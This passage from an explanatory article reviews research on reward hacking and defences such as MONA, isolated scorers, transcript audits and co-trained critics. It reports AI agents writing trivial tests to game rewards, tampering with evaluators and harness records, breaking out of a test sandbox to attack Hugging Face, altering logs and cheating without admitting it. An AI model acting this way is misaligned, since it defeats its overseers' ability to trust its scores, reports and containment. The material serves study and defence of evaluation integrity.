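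The extra change appeared only among recommenders with more than about 60% accuracy. Below that level, population-based training produced less change than ordinary training. It seems that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the incentive, so a test on a weak one might have missed the problem. The simulation's rules guarantee some change in the users whatever the recommender does, so the experiment measures how much selection adds to it.

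A company could add an outer layer of selection without meaning to. Suppose it trains several versions of the support agent on individual replies, gives each version its own 100 users for a month, and keeps the version with the best average score. A version that drives away 30 users who have hard requests scores 84.3% and beats an equally skilled version that keeps everyone and scores 74%. Choosing between versions this way rewards losing users, even though training on individual replies did not.

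Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. With $N$ learners and $N$ copies of the environment, each learner moves to the next copy after every step. In the prediction test, a learner that predicts just above 0.5 still incurs the extra 0.25, but the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. If $N$ is larger than the selection interval, the next ranking happens before any learner returns to a copy it has changed.

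Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour in both unit tests almost to the level of learners trained without selection. The main exceptions were small populations with short intervals between selections. With ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The method failed in the recommender simulation. Under population-based training, it made no clear difference to how fast or how far users changed, and without that training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting, because the copies diverge and the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another. Real users would probably cause another problem, because the method assumes that what happens in one copy doesn't affect the others, but people who use different versions of a product talk to each other.

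### Rewarding one step at a time

A learner that considered only its immediate reward would gain nothing from changing its later inputs. It would also gain nothing from planning, so it would do poorly on any task in which early steps prepare for later ones. Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a way to keep some of the planning.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) divides reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action gets a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates the answer. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent needs a combination of at least two steps to get the high return. For example, it might write an easy test and later pass it with bad code.

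They regard multi-step hacks as the harder problem. An early action can undermine the evaluation of a later one, and a long sequence can lead to situations that no human evaluator has seen. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice it, which fails if they can't tell that anything is wrong. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say the aim is to get agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict, without assuming that humans would notice bad behaviour.

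Ordinary reinforcement learning, written for a single choice in state $s_i$, looks for

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_i,a) + \sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\right].$$

The sum gives an action credit for everything that follows from it, whether the action prepared honest work or weakened a later test. Myopic optimization drops the sum and keeps only $r(s_i,a)$. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", then adds a second reward for the same action:

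$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a\; \left[r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\right].$$

The immediate reward is $r^I$. The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person or a model trained on people's judgements, and may take as long as it needs to make the forecast. But the forecast must not depend on what the action led to, because that could bring back the credit for influence.

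In the support example, a reviewer could score each reply by how likely it seemed to solve the customer's problem. If a curt reply drove the customer away and the monthly average rose, the agent would get no credit for the rise, even if the reviewer didn't know that losing customers can raise an average.

Scoring each step does not by itself remove the gain from influence. If a developer rewards every step but trains the agent on the total, an early step still gets credit for high scores later. Farquhar and colleagues stress that their method differs from the usual form of process oversight in this respect. Under ordinary training, an agent learns a process that looks good at each step and also leads to a high final reward, which may come from a hack.

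### What the agent still gains by controlling

Farquhar and colleagues support the method with a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could get a higher reward by controlling that variable directly. To find these incentives, they draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to whatever it affects. The theorem is that an agent has this incentive over a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to a reward its objective counts.

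Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the action $a_i$ lies at the start of a long path:

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

In this diagram, $s_i$ is the state that the action affects directly. Every later state and reward lies on a path of this kind, so the agent has a control incentive over all of them. Under MONA, the objective for $a_i$ doesn't count later rewards, so a path to a counted reward can only run from the action through $s_i$ to one of the two rewards for that step, $r^I_i$ or $r^A_i$. The agent therefore has a control incentive over $s_i$ and those two rewards, but not over any later state or reward.

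In Krueger and colleagues' terms, MONA hides the incentive without removing it, since blocking a camera or writing an easy test would still raise the agent's total return. Their warning about outer selection should therefore apply to MONA too. If a developer trained twenty agents with MONA and released the one with the highest total return, that selection could favour an agent that had found a multi-step hack by chance. The theorem doesn't cover this selection because it applies only to a single agent's objective.

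The argument also concerns what the agent has reason to do, which doesn't determine what it will do. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good, and then exploit it. They consider this much less dangerous than a search for hacks, because harmful strategies that appear successful over a long period should be hard to find by accident. They also note that a model might acquire lasting aims from other parts of its training and pursue a multi-step hack to achieve them.

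### An agent that writes its own tests

In the main experiment with language models, an agent writes part of its own evaluation. In each episode, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, reads a simple programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes a program. The experimenters score the program on those same tests.

The problems come from a cleaned and extended version of a public collection, with 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. The model could already solve most such problems, so the researchers lowered its starting performance to leave room for improvement through training. They did this by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions.

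The reward for the first step came from a separate copy of the model that graded the tests and did not change during training. It gave each test 1 point if both the input was valid and the expected answer was correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 if neither did. It did not check whether the tests covered the problem. The reward for the second step was the fraction of the tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The first step's reward had a tenth of the weight of the second's.

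Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted towards the earlier decision about which tests to write. In a simplified case without the length penalty, the grader gives full marks, worth 0.1 after weighting, to both a varied set of tests and a set of ten easy ones. If the program passes 60% of the varied tests and all of the easy ones, the episode totals are 0.7 and 1.1. Ordinary training therefore favours the easy tests. MONA credits the test-writing step with 0.1 in both cases.

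Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds. They measured real performance with ten to twenty high-quality tests per problem, none of them written by the agent. Ordinary training led to a high measured reward but poor programs. MONA's programs were better despite a lower measured reward, so a developer who looked only at the training reward would have kept the worse agent.

The transcripts show how the gap opened. At first the model wrote narrow but mostly correct tests, and its programs had obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers instead of the smaller. After 300 to 400 training steps both agents wrote better code, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower than the MONA agent's. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word in a string, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string. The MONA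 agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string of spaces.

After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was openly hacking its reward. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list, which takes only eight more characters of code and adds 0.016 to the length penalty. Farquhar and colleagues think this penalty strengthened the ordinary agent's tendency to hack its reward. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

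The comparison is strong because the overseer was equally careless with both agents. MONA worked without a grader who could recognise an easy test. The experimenters also confirmed that both agents tried the hack during training, so the MONA agent had the chance to learn it.

But the result depends partly on how the model behaved before training. The grader's marks were the same for varied and easy tests (0.1 in both cases). Easy tests are also easier to get right, so training on those marks alone could even lead an agent to favour them. The MONA agent kept writing useful tests, presumably because the model already tended to and training did little to discourage it. An agent that started with trivial tests might have kept writing them.

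### Blocking the camera

To study sequences longer than two steps, Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent has at most 50 moves, and it gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want it to push in exactly one box. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then collect the reward twice. If the intended solution takes 10 moves and the hack takes 25, the returns are 0.90 and 1.75.

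The researchers computed the approval from a policy that already performed the task as intended. With this approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in one box. As the researchers increased the number of future steps that training took into account, the agent became more likely to block the camera.

When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Longer horizons were safe if blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one. A developer wouldn't normally know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues advise estimating it cautiously.

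They also trained neural networks on the task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data released with the original work. Ordinary training produced hacking in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA produced no hacking and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started from a network that always hacked, and training with MONA removed the behaviour. This suggests that MONA changes what training reinforces, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

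This is weaker evidence than the test-writing experiment, because the approval already contained the right answer. Computing it required a second reward function that gave a positive reward for the first box and penalised any others. A developer with that function could have trained the agent on it directly.

In a third experiment, with simulated loan applications, a model learned to pass a forbidden fact to its own later decision in disguised form under ordinary training, but not under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues also tried an auction with two competing agents, expecting them to learn under ordinary training to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways to collude but never settled on one, and ended up bidding much as they did under MONA. The auction therefore doesn't show whether MONA would prevent collusion.

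### Gaming the approver

MONA doesn't remove the gain from hacks that fit within a single step. In the test-writing task, the agent could still write a program that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The reward for that program arrives in the same step, so myopic training reinforces it. Myopic training also reinforces flattery if the user rates each answer immediately.

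The size of a step therefore matters. If a step covers a whole support conversation, the agent can confuse a customer early and collect a good rating at the end. If each reply is a step, an early reply gets no credit for the customer's final rating. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. A very capable agent might do serious harm even in a short step.

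Under the theorem, the agent also still has a control incentive over $r^A$, meaning it can gain by making the approver believe that an action will turn out well. Farquhar and colleagues expect single-step hacks like this to be easier to catch, since the overseer has one action to examine rather than a long chain. That seems reasonable, but catching them then depends entirely on the overseer's judgement of that action.

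*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) gives an example of such judgements going wrong. In its experiments, an agent is trained to edit video with software tools and receives a judge's score for each turn as well as a reward for the final result. After the thirtieth training update, the judge's scores kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent continued to call tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final edit. One explanation in the paper is that the agent overused behaviour the judge scored highly and ran out of turns.

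Reducing the weight of the judge's scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 helped. Later training then relied on the outcome alone, which is nearly the opposite of MONA. This change makes sense where developers can trust the outcome reward, as they presumably could here. If the agent could tamper with the outcome, the same change would restore the gain from tampering. The experiment didn't use MONA's objective, so it shows only that an agent can learn to please a step-by-step judge at the expense of its task.

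Part of the problem may be how training combines the scores. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that earlier work identified summing future step rewards as a primary cause of this kind of hacking. That work reduced the hacking by giving each step the minimum of the future rewards instead of their sum. Suppose an agent can finish a task in two steps scored 0.8 each, or add a pointless third step scored 0.1. The third step raises the sum from 1.6 to 1.7 but lowers the minimum from 0.8 to 0.1.

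The minimum rule still counts future scores, so an early action that makes a later judge more lenient could raise the lowest of them, and the agent would get credit for it. MONA prevents this by excluding all later scores, but it doesn't correct for a judge who already overrates the current step.

### Learning the approval

The grid experiments used an approver with perfect knowledge of the intended behaviour. A real developer would often have to train a model to approve actions, and that model would make mistakes. Heath tried this in the camera grid by training one simple classifier to predict whether an action belonged to intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to a hack. He used the difference between their outputs as the approval.

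The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Its average return was −0.363. An agent that wandered until the move limit would get −0.5, so this one mostly failed. Heath points out that an agent that can't do the task has little opportunity to hack it.

The training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most used a single random seed. With more training, the agent might have learned the task, or it might have found ways to exploit the classifiers. The work has not been peer reviewed. It also took its 91.5% and 0.0% hacking rates from the original data rather than repeating the full neural-network training, so it adds little independent support for MONA. It does show that MONA's success with perfect approval might not carry over to approval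 that a model has learned.

### What it costs

MONA will usually achieve less measured reward than ordinary training because it doesn't try to maximise the total. Whether this is a loss depends on where ordinary training's extra reward comes from. In the test-writing experiment, it came from easy tests, and the MONA agent wrote better programs despite getting less reward.

Where the measured reward is accurate, the agent can lose real performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its thirty-seventh move in their second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. An agent trained with MONA learns only strategies whose steps look promising to its overseer, so it misses good ideas that the overseer can't recognise.

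An agent trained on approval can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action is the return an expert would expect from taking over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained perfectly on this approval gets at least as high a return as the expert. If the approval came from the best possible policy, the agent would match that policy. But these results concern the measured reward. If the policy with the highest measured reward blocks the camera, approval based on that policy would teach the agent to block the camera too.

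*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states more generally that step rewards preserve good outcomes only if every action that is best by total step reward is also best for the final outcome. The agent will choose a worse action if the step rewards rank it first, and may choose it if they rank it equal with the best one. The grader in the test-writing task created such a tie between varied and easy tests. The paper also warns that scores based only on the latest event can miss earlier evidence that changes the value of an action. A reviewer who reads one support reply without the preceding conversation could make the same mistake.

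Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did great harm, so better monitoring was worth trying first. They expected the case for MONA to grow stronger as agents became better at hiding what they did. They also suggested MONA for weaker systems when developers couldn't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and didn't trust their monitor to catch them all.

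To choose the approval term in the promotion example, the overseer has to know how strongly promotion affects demand and whether the effect is good for the people who buy. With no approval term, a myopic agent settles at the stable intensity of 4/3, as it did under retraining. If the overseer thinks customers benefit from hearing about the product, it can add approval of 0.5 for each unit of intensity, and the agent settles at 2, the performative optimum. If each unit of extra demand does 2 units of harm, the overseer can instead subtract 0.25 for each unit of intensity, and the agent settles at 1, which is the best intensity once the harm is counted.

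## The case for keeping the scorer out of the agent's reach

MONA leaves an agent able to weaken its own evaluation but does not reward it for doing so. A more direct response is to remove that ability by separating the agent from its evaluator, which requires no change to how the agent learns. This approach treats many feedback loops as faults of system design that let the agent write to something its evaluator later reads.

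### What an agent and its scorer can share

Suppose a developer asks an agent to train an image classifier. The score can depend on the classifier $y$ that the agent produces, the metric code $f$, the held-out test data $D$, and a log $L$ of how the agent worked:

$$\tilde{r} = f(y, D, L).$$

The developer wants the agent to affect the score only by improving $y$. If everything sits in one folder, the agent can also edit the metric code, replace the test data or rewrite the log. It can also benefit from the test data without changing them, for example by training a classifier on the test images, which will then score well on those images but may do no better on others.

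Read-only access, one of developers' three main protections, lets the agent see a file but not change it. This suits unit tests that a programmer would normally consult, but it doesn't stop the agent from writing a program that just returns the answers those tests expect.

Isolation keeps an item where the agent can neither read nor change it. Test data, answer keys and hidden tests need this protection. Isolation works only if it blocks every route to the item, including any service the agent shares with other programs.

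In independent re-scoring, the developer waits until the agent has finished, then scores its classifier elsewhere with a clean copy of the metric code. Any edits the agent made to its own copy then don't affect the final score. Re-scoring doesn't help if the agent has already trained on the test data, and it gives little protection if the clean scorer relies on a log that the agent could alter.

### Locking the metric code

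*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested these protections on agents that edit machine-learning code. The agents had to improve a model that predicted credit risk, classified small images or judged the sentiment of sentences. The agents ran on two small open models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters. The researchers checked whether the agents compromised the evaluation by tampering with the evaluator or by using the test data during training.

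They first ran a scripted attacker that always tried both. Then they prompted ordinary agents to get a better score, without suggesting cheating. The table gives the share of runs in which a compromise succeeded. This share was the same for both models.

| Protection | Scripted tampering | Scripted use of test data | Ordinary agents, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Clean scorer | 0% | 100% | 0% |
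| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every compromise by an ordinary agent was evaluator tampering. When the agents could edit the evaluator, reported scores were often well above the trusted ones, which means many of these edits were not harmless.

The 50% figure combines two agent designs with equal numbers of runs. Both designs may have tampered about half the time, or one may have always tampered and the other never. The zeros show only that no tampering succeeded, although the abstract says that locking the evaluator eliminated tampering attempts. With a clean scorer, the experimenters' software replaces the agent's reported score with the trusted one, so an edited script can't change the result. An agent that kept trying might find a gap that the experiment didn't include, such as an escape from the workspace.

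Locking the evaluator increased the median runtime of the ordinary agents by about 25–31%. The full set of protections added only about 2% for a control agent that made no edits. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the ordinary agents' more frequent evaluations, each of which needed extra trusted checks.

### Cheating on established benchmarks

CAISI, the AI centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched the logs of its own agent tests for cheating and published the results in late 2025. It counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule. Either way, the score no longer reflects the ability the evaluator wanted to test.

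One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real past bugs in open-source software. Five models tried to change the test files, but CAISI reports that this never worked, because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. One of those models, OpenAI's o4-mini, also passed five of the 498 tasks without a proper fix, because the tests, though out of its reach, were too weak to detect the problem. In one case it disabled a failing check in the software instead of correcting the cause.

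In another benchmark, CVE-Bench, an agent has to use a specified software flaw to cause some effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. The scorer checks whether the effect has occurred. GPT-4o got credit by overwhelming a server with data, without using the flaw. Separating the scorer from the agent wouldn't easily fix this, because the scorer reads the state of the server, which the agent has to change to do the task. The scorer needs a better check of how the change came about.

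CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends keeping agents from editing files used in scoring, adding hidden tests, and removing files that reveal the solution. It also recommends restricting internet access where the tasks allow it. Agents had used the internet to find published solutions, but also to install software and read documentation, as people do in real work, so cutting off access can make an agent look less capable than it would be in use. CAISI decided to run its coding tests offline but to allow software installation and some approved websites in its cybersecurity tests.

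Because no set of barriers will block every shortcut, CAISI also advises evaluators to state the rules clearly and review transcripts for violations. It found that language models reviewed transcripts more reliably when they were given the intended solution, and that combining several reviewers' judgments reduced the effect of one reviewer's mistakes.

In these tests, successful cheating was fairly rare on most benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. In July 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. The two institutes tested different models on different tasks, so their findings don't establish a trend. Still, evaluators can't assume that newer models will refrain from tampering with a scorer they can reach.

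### Edits that later versions inherit

A scorer within the agent's reach does more damage when the agent is improving itself. Such an agent edits its own harness, the program that gives the language model tools, runs it on tasks and stores the results. The system scores each new version of the harness and builds on the versions it selects. If the harness contains the scoring code or the results file, an edit to either can affect which versions the system selects.

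Suppose version A solves 63 of 100 tasks. Version B solves 60, but its harness also records five unfinished tasks as solved, which gives it a score of 65. The system keeps B, and later versions inherit the faulty count. This is the outer selection that Krueger and colleagues warned about. An accurate scorer outside the harness would give A 63 and B 60, so the system would keep A.

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, searched for such edits in the published records of four self-improving systems. They added a fifth system, ScientistOne, whose agents do automated research and change their workspace but not their own harness. To measure auditor accuracy, they first inserted known tampering into real harness changes and paired each bad edit with a harmless one in the same place that appeared to serve the same purpose. The auditor they chose,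 the low-cost model GPT-5.6 Luna, located 74.9% of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. They then ran it on every round of the real records.

| System | Rounds with a flagged edit | Flagged edits in the final best agent (average) |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

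HyperAgents and DGM ran for 80 to 100 rounds, and some edits from their first ten rounds were still active at the end. These edits may have survived because they raised the score or because they arrived alongside useful changes, and the persistence data don't show which.

The percentages are based on the auditor model's judgments, not confirmed cases of cheating. If a round contained ten harmless edits and the auditor had an independent 6.3% chance of flagging each, it would flag at least one in about 48% of such rounds. The true false-alarm rate may be lower, because the harmless edits in the trial were designed to resemble tampering. The auditor also missed a quarter of the bad edits in the trial, and similar misses would make the reported percentages too low.

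The definition of tampering is also broad. It includes incomplete records and results attributed to the wrong version, and it requires neither intent nor a higher score. The 84.6% for ADAS is therefore not the share of rounds with an inflated score.

Protecting only the metric code would leave much of the problem in place, because many of the flagged edits were made elsewhere. In HyperAgents 59% of them concerned evaluation, but in ADAS the largest group, 42%, concerned how the agent ran, and in DGM 30% concerned how it recorded results. Wang, Zhang and Shao call for reliable records of where each result came from and continuous audits, as well as tamper-proof evaluation channels.

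### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 agents in an internal OpenAI test went far beyond their own workspace, partly to learn how they would be scored. The test, called ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a program through a specified flaw and return a secret string, or flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but it gave them access to a shared service for installing software, which they found ways to use to exchange messages and reach the internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

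Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Most of the agents already had the correct flag, which they had worked out without breaking into the program. But some had read the benchmark's paper and public code, and word spread that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they looked for a way to make it seem that they had exploited the intended flaw.

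Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, and less to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver.

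The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. METR used language models to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The models tagged 97 agents as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other runs, so at least 86 agents had both tags. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

OpenAI's version of the scorer lacked the check that the agents were trying to get past. It would have accepted the flags they already had, so the attack could not improve their scores. The agents had adapted to a scorer that existed only in the benchmark's published description. This complicates the advice to use hidden tests. Hiding the test stops an agent from fitting its answer to it, but a persistent agent may try to find out what the test is.

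The incident also raised doubts about the log. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined (about 7%) contained altered records of what an agent had done. All the alterations METR found were small trials, but it could not rule out having missed better-hidden ones. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because METR thought a scorer that checked transcripts would have used records like those METR was given. Until someone resolves this, a transcript from such an agent is doubtful evidence of how it reached its answer.

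The agents made little effort to alter the record of their reasoning, and OpenAI says its current system for monitoring that reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. It had not applied such monitoring to this test. However, AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, so this monitoring can miss cheating.

Earlier gaps in the barriers may have contributed to the behaviour. During training, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden original and copied it, and the high reward it received reinforced the cheating. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs behind the model that drove the attack. A gap can therefore spoil one score and, through training, may also teach the agent to look for other gaps.

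OpenAI responded with stronger isolation, but it is also expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent did a task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

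### Feedback that comes from the world

The company with the support agent could apply every protection in this section. It could store the ratings where the agent can't reach them, calculate the average with clean code and keep its own log. Without any tampering, the agent could still raise its score by driving away users with hard requests. The agent affects the score through its customers, and it can't do its job without affecting them.

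The promotion agent has the same effect on demand. A locked sales ledger would accurately record that demand had risen by a third, but it would not stop the agent from raising demand or benefiting from the rise. If a company judged an agent by public opinion, it could hire an independent pollster, but the agent could still have changed the opinions that the pollster measured. In MONA's test-writing experiment, the developers could have scored the programs on tests written by someone else, whereas the pollster has no second public, unaffected by the agent, to survey instead.

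Separation can still protect the records needed to notice the change. If the company keeps its own list of the original users, the agent can't hide the ones who left. The company could also keep some users away from the agent and compare them with the users it reaches. That comparison is weaker if the two groups talk to each other, and impossible if the agent affects everyone at once, as it might through a market price or an election.

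## The case for an evaluator that learns alongside the agent

A scorer that the agent can't influence may still become less useful, because the agent's mistakes change as it learns. Advice about which button to press helps an inexperienced agent, but does little for one whose remaining errors are in planning. Some researchers therefore train the evaluator alongside the agent, or update the tasks and criteria as the agent improves. This is the fullest form of dynamic oversight, and it makes co-adaptation a deliberate part of training.

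### A critic that trains with the agent

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, make this case for critics, language models that comment in words on an agent's attempts. They first checked whether an agent's mistakes change during training. They collected a small Qwen model's failures on the same held-out tasks early, midway and late in training, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each. In online shopping and search tasks, early and late failures had clearly different causes. In household and science tasks the causes overlapped more, but the most common ones still shifted.

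Their method, ECHO, trains the critic and the agent in the same loop:

1. The agent attempts a task, and an external reward model gives the attempt a score $s_o$ between 0 and 1.
2. The critic reads the task, the attempt and the score, and writes eight separate critiques.
3. The agent tries the task eight more times, each time with one of the critiques added to its instructions.
4. The reward model gives each new attempt a score $s_r$.
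5. Training makes the agent more likely to produce the better attempts, and the critic more likely to produce the critiques that led to them.

The critic's reward for a critique is

$$r_c = \ln\left(\frac{1 - s_o + \eta}{1 - s_r + \eta}\right),$$

with $\eta = 0.1$ in the experiments. The logarithm makes improvements near the top of the scale count for more. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns the critic 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. Li and colleagues chose this formula because the last few mistakes are usually the hardest to find. When they used the plain difference in scores instead, results fell by two to four points on the two environments where they tried it.

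The first attempt's score, $s_o$, has no effect on what the critic learns, although the formula appears to reward improvement over that score. Training compares eight critiques of the same first attempt, so $s_o$ adds the same amount to each reward and cancels out. The comparison therefore depends only on the new attempt's score, which also determines the agent's reward, and neither model earns more by revealing that a high score is undeserved.

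### What happened when the critic stopped learning

Li and colleagues presented ECHO at ACL, a major language-processing conference, in July 2026. They tested it with two small Qwen models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, and used the same kind of model for the critic as for the agent. The table lists the smaller model's score first. "No critic" means ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward model.

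| Environment | No critic | Frozen critic | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying items on a simulated website (WebShop) | 82.4 / 83.6 | 83.6 / 85.0 | 90.0 / 90.0 |
| Household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) | 87.5 / 89.5 | 85.8 / 92.5 | 91.3 / 93.8 |
| Simulated science experiments (SciWorld) | 79.1 / 81.2 | 68.6 / 72.2 | 82.9 / 85.6 |
| Answering questions by searching (DeepSearch) | 33.3 / 42.3 | 40.3 / 42.5 | 47.3 / 46.8 |
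| Average | 70.6 / 74.1 | 69.5 / 73.0 | 77.9 / 79.0 |

On average, a frozen critic was slightly worse than no critic, entirely because it lowered the agents' scores by 9 to 11 points in the science experiments. It helped in five of the six other comparisons. Li and colleagues suggest that in complex environments the agent follows outdated advice too closely, so the critiques become noise.

The comparison may not isolate staleness, though, because the critic seems to have been frozen from the start and so never learned anything about these tasks. A critic that trained for half the run and then stopped would better test whether good advice goes out of date. The training curves give some evidence that it does. On the shopping tasks, the agent with a frozen critic did well early on, then improved more slowly until ECHO overtook it.

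The critiques also became more specific during training, as the argument implies they should. On the shopping tasks, general advice fell from 62% of critiques early in training to 9% late, while comments on a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. Late critiques raised the average reward by 7.5 points, compared with 0.2 points when the agent tried again without a critique.

### Updating the judge and the tasks together

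ECHO changes the critic but leaves the tasks alone. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, update the agent, a judge of its individual steps, and the tasks. The judge is a language model that votes $m$ times on each step, where a vote $S_j$ is 1 for a good step and −1 for a bad one. The outcome $O$ of the whole attempt is also 1 or −1. The agent's reward for step $i$ is

$$R_i = O + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j,$$

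and the judge's reward for a vote is $R_i S_j$. The judge thus learns partly from the outcome and partly from its own other votes.

Suppose an attempt succeeds, but two of three votes call a step bad. Then $R_i = 1 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$, so the single approving vote earns $\tfrac23$ and the two others lose $\tfrac23$. Whenever the votes split, this rule moves the judge towards agreeing with the outcome, even if most of its votes disagreed. That is useful if the outcome is accurate, but if the agent passed by rewriting a test, the rule would teach the judge to approve of the rewriting.

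Removing the outcome $O$ would be worse, because the reward would then be just the average vote. If two votes approved a step and one rejected it, the approving votes would gain $\tfrac13$ and the rejecting vote would lose $\tfrac13$. The judge would learn to agree with its own majority whether or not the majority was right. A judge can't correct itself from its own votes alone, so this method depends on $O$ coming from a source other than those votes.

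The tasks change with the agent's success rate. A language model writes a harder version of a task if the agent solves it more than 80% of the time, and an easier version if the agent solves it less than 20% of the time. The judge's comments on the agent's errors guide the rewriting. The system keeps a harder version only if the agent solves it less often than the original but still more than 20% of the time. Avoiding extremes also helps the judge, because an agent that always succeeds or always fails gives the judge examples of only one kind.

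On OSWorld, a collection of tasks in ordinary desktop software, training only the agent raised its score from 40.4% to 48.3%. Training the judge too raised it to 49.6%, and also adapting the tasks raised it to 52.1%. On ALFWorld's household tasks, the corresponding scores were 39.0%, 51.1%, 55.6% and 60.2%. Most of the gain came from training the agent against a fixed judge, but training the judge and adapting the tasks each helped further, including on types of task left out of training.

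The judge remained weak on the household tasks. Its accuracy on individual steps rose from 47.0% to 56.4%, for a judgement with two possible answers. Wang, Xie and colleagues prove that enough votes can make up for this if the chance of approving a step from a successful attempt and the chance of rejecting one from a failed attempt add up to more than 1. The average vote will then eventually rank the step from the successful attempt higher. This can take many votes. When the two chances add up to 1.2, a hundred votes guarantee the right order at least 63% of the time, and three votes, the number used in the experiments, give almost no guarantee. Because the right order is defined by the outcomes, a wrong outcome would go undetected however many votes were taken.

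### Changing what the evaluator examines during a run

An evaluator can also adapt within a single task, without any training. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a long run into stages and uses the results of one stage to decide how closely to examine the next. Before the run, a language model drafts several plans from the task's instructions and the available tools, and the system keeps the milestones that most plans share. When the agent reaches a milestone, the evaluator scores the stretch of work that led to it on up to seven qualities, such as progress, safety and tool use.

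It then shifts its attention towards whatever went badly. The weight of quality $d$ changes according to

$$w_d^{\text{new}} \propto w_d \exp\big((1 - s_d) + u_d\big),$$

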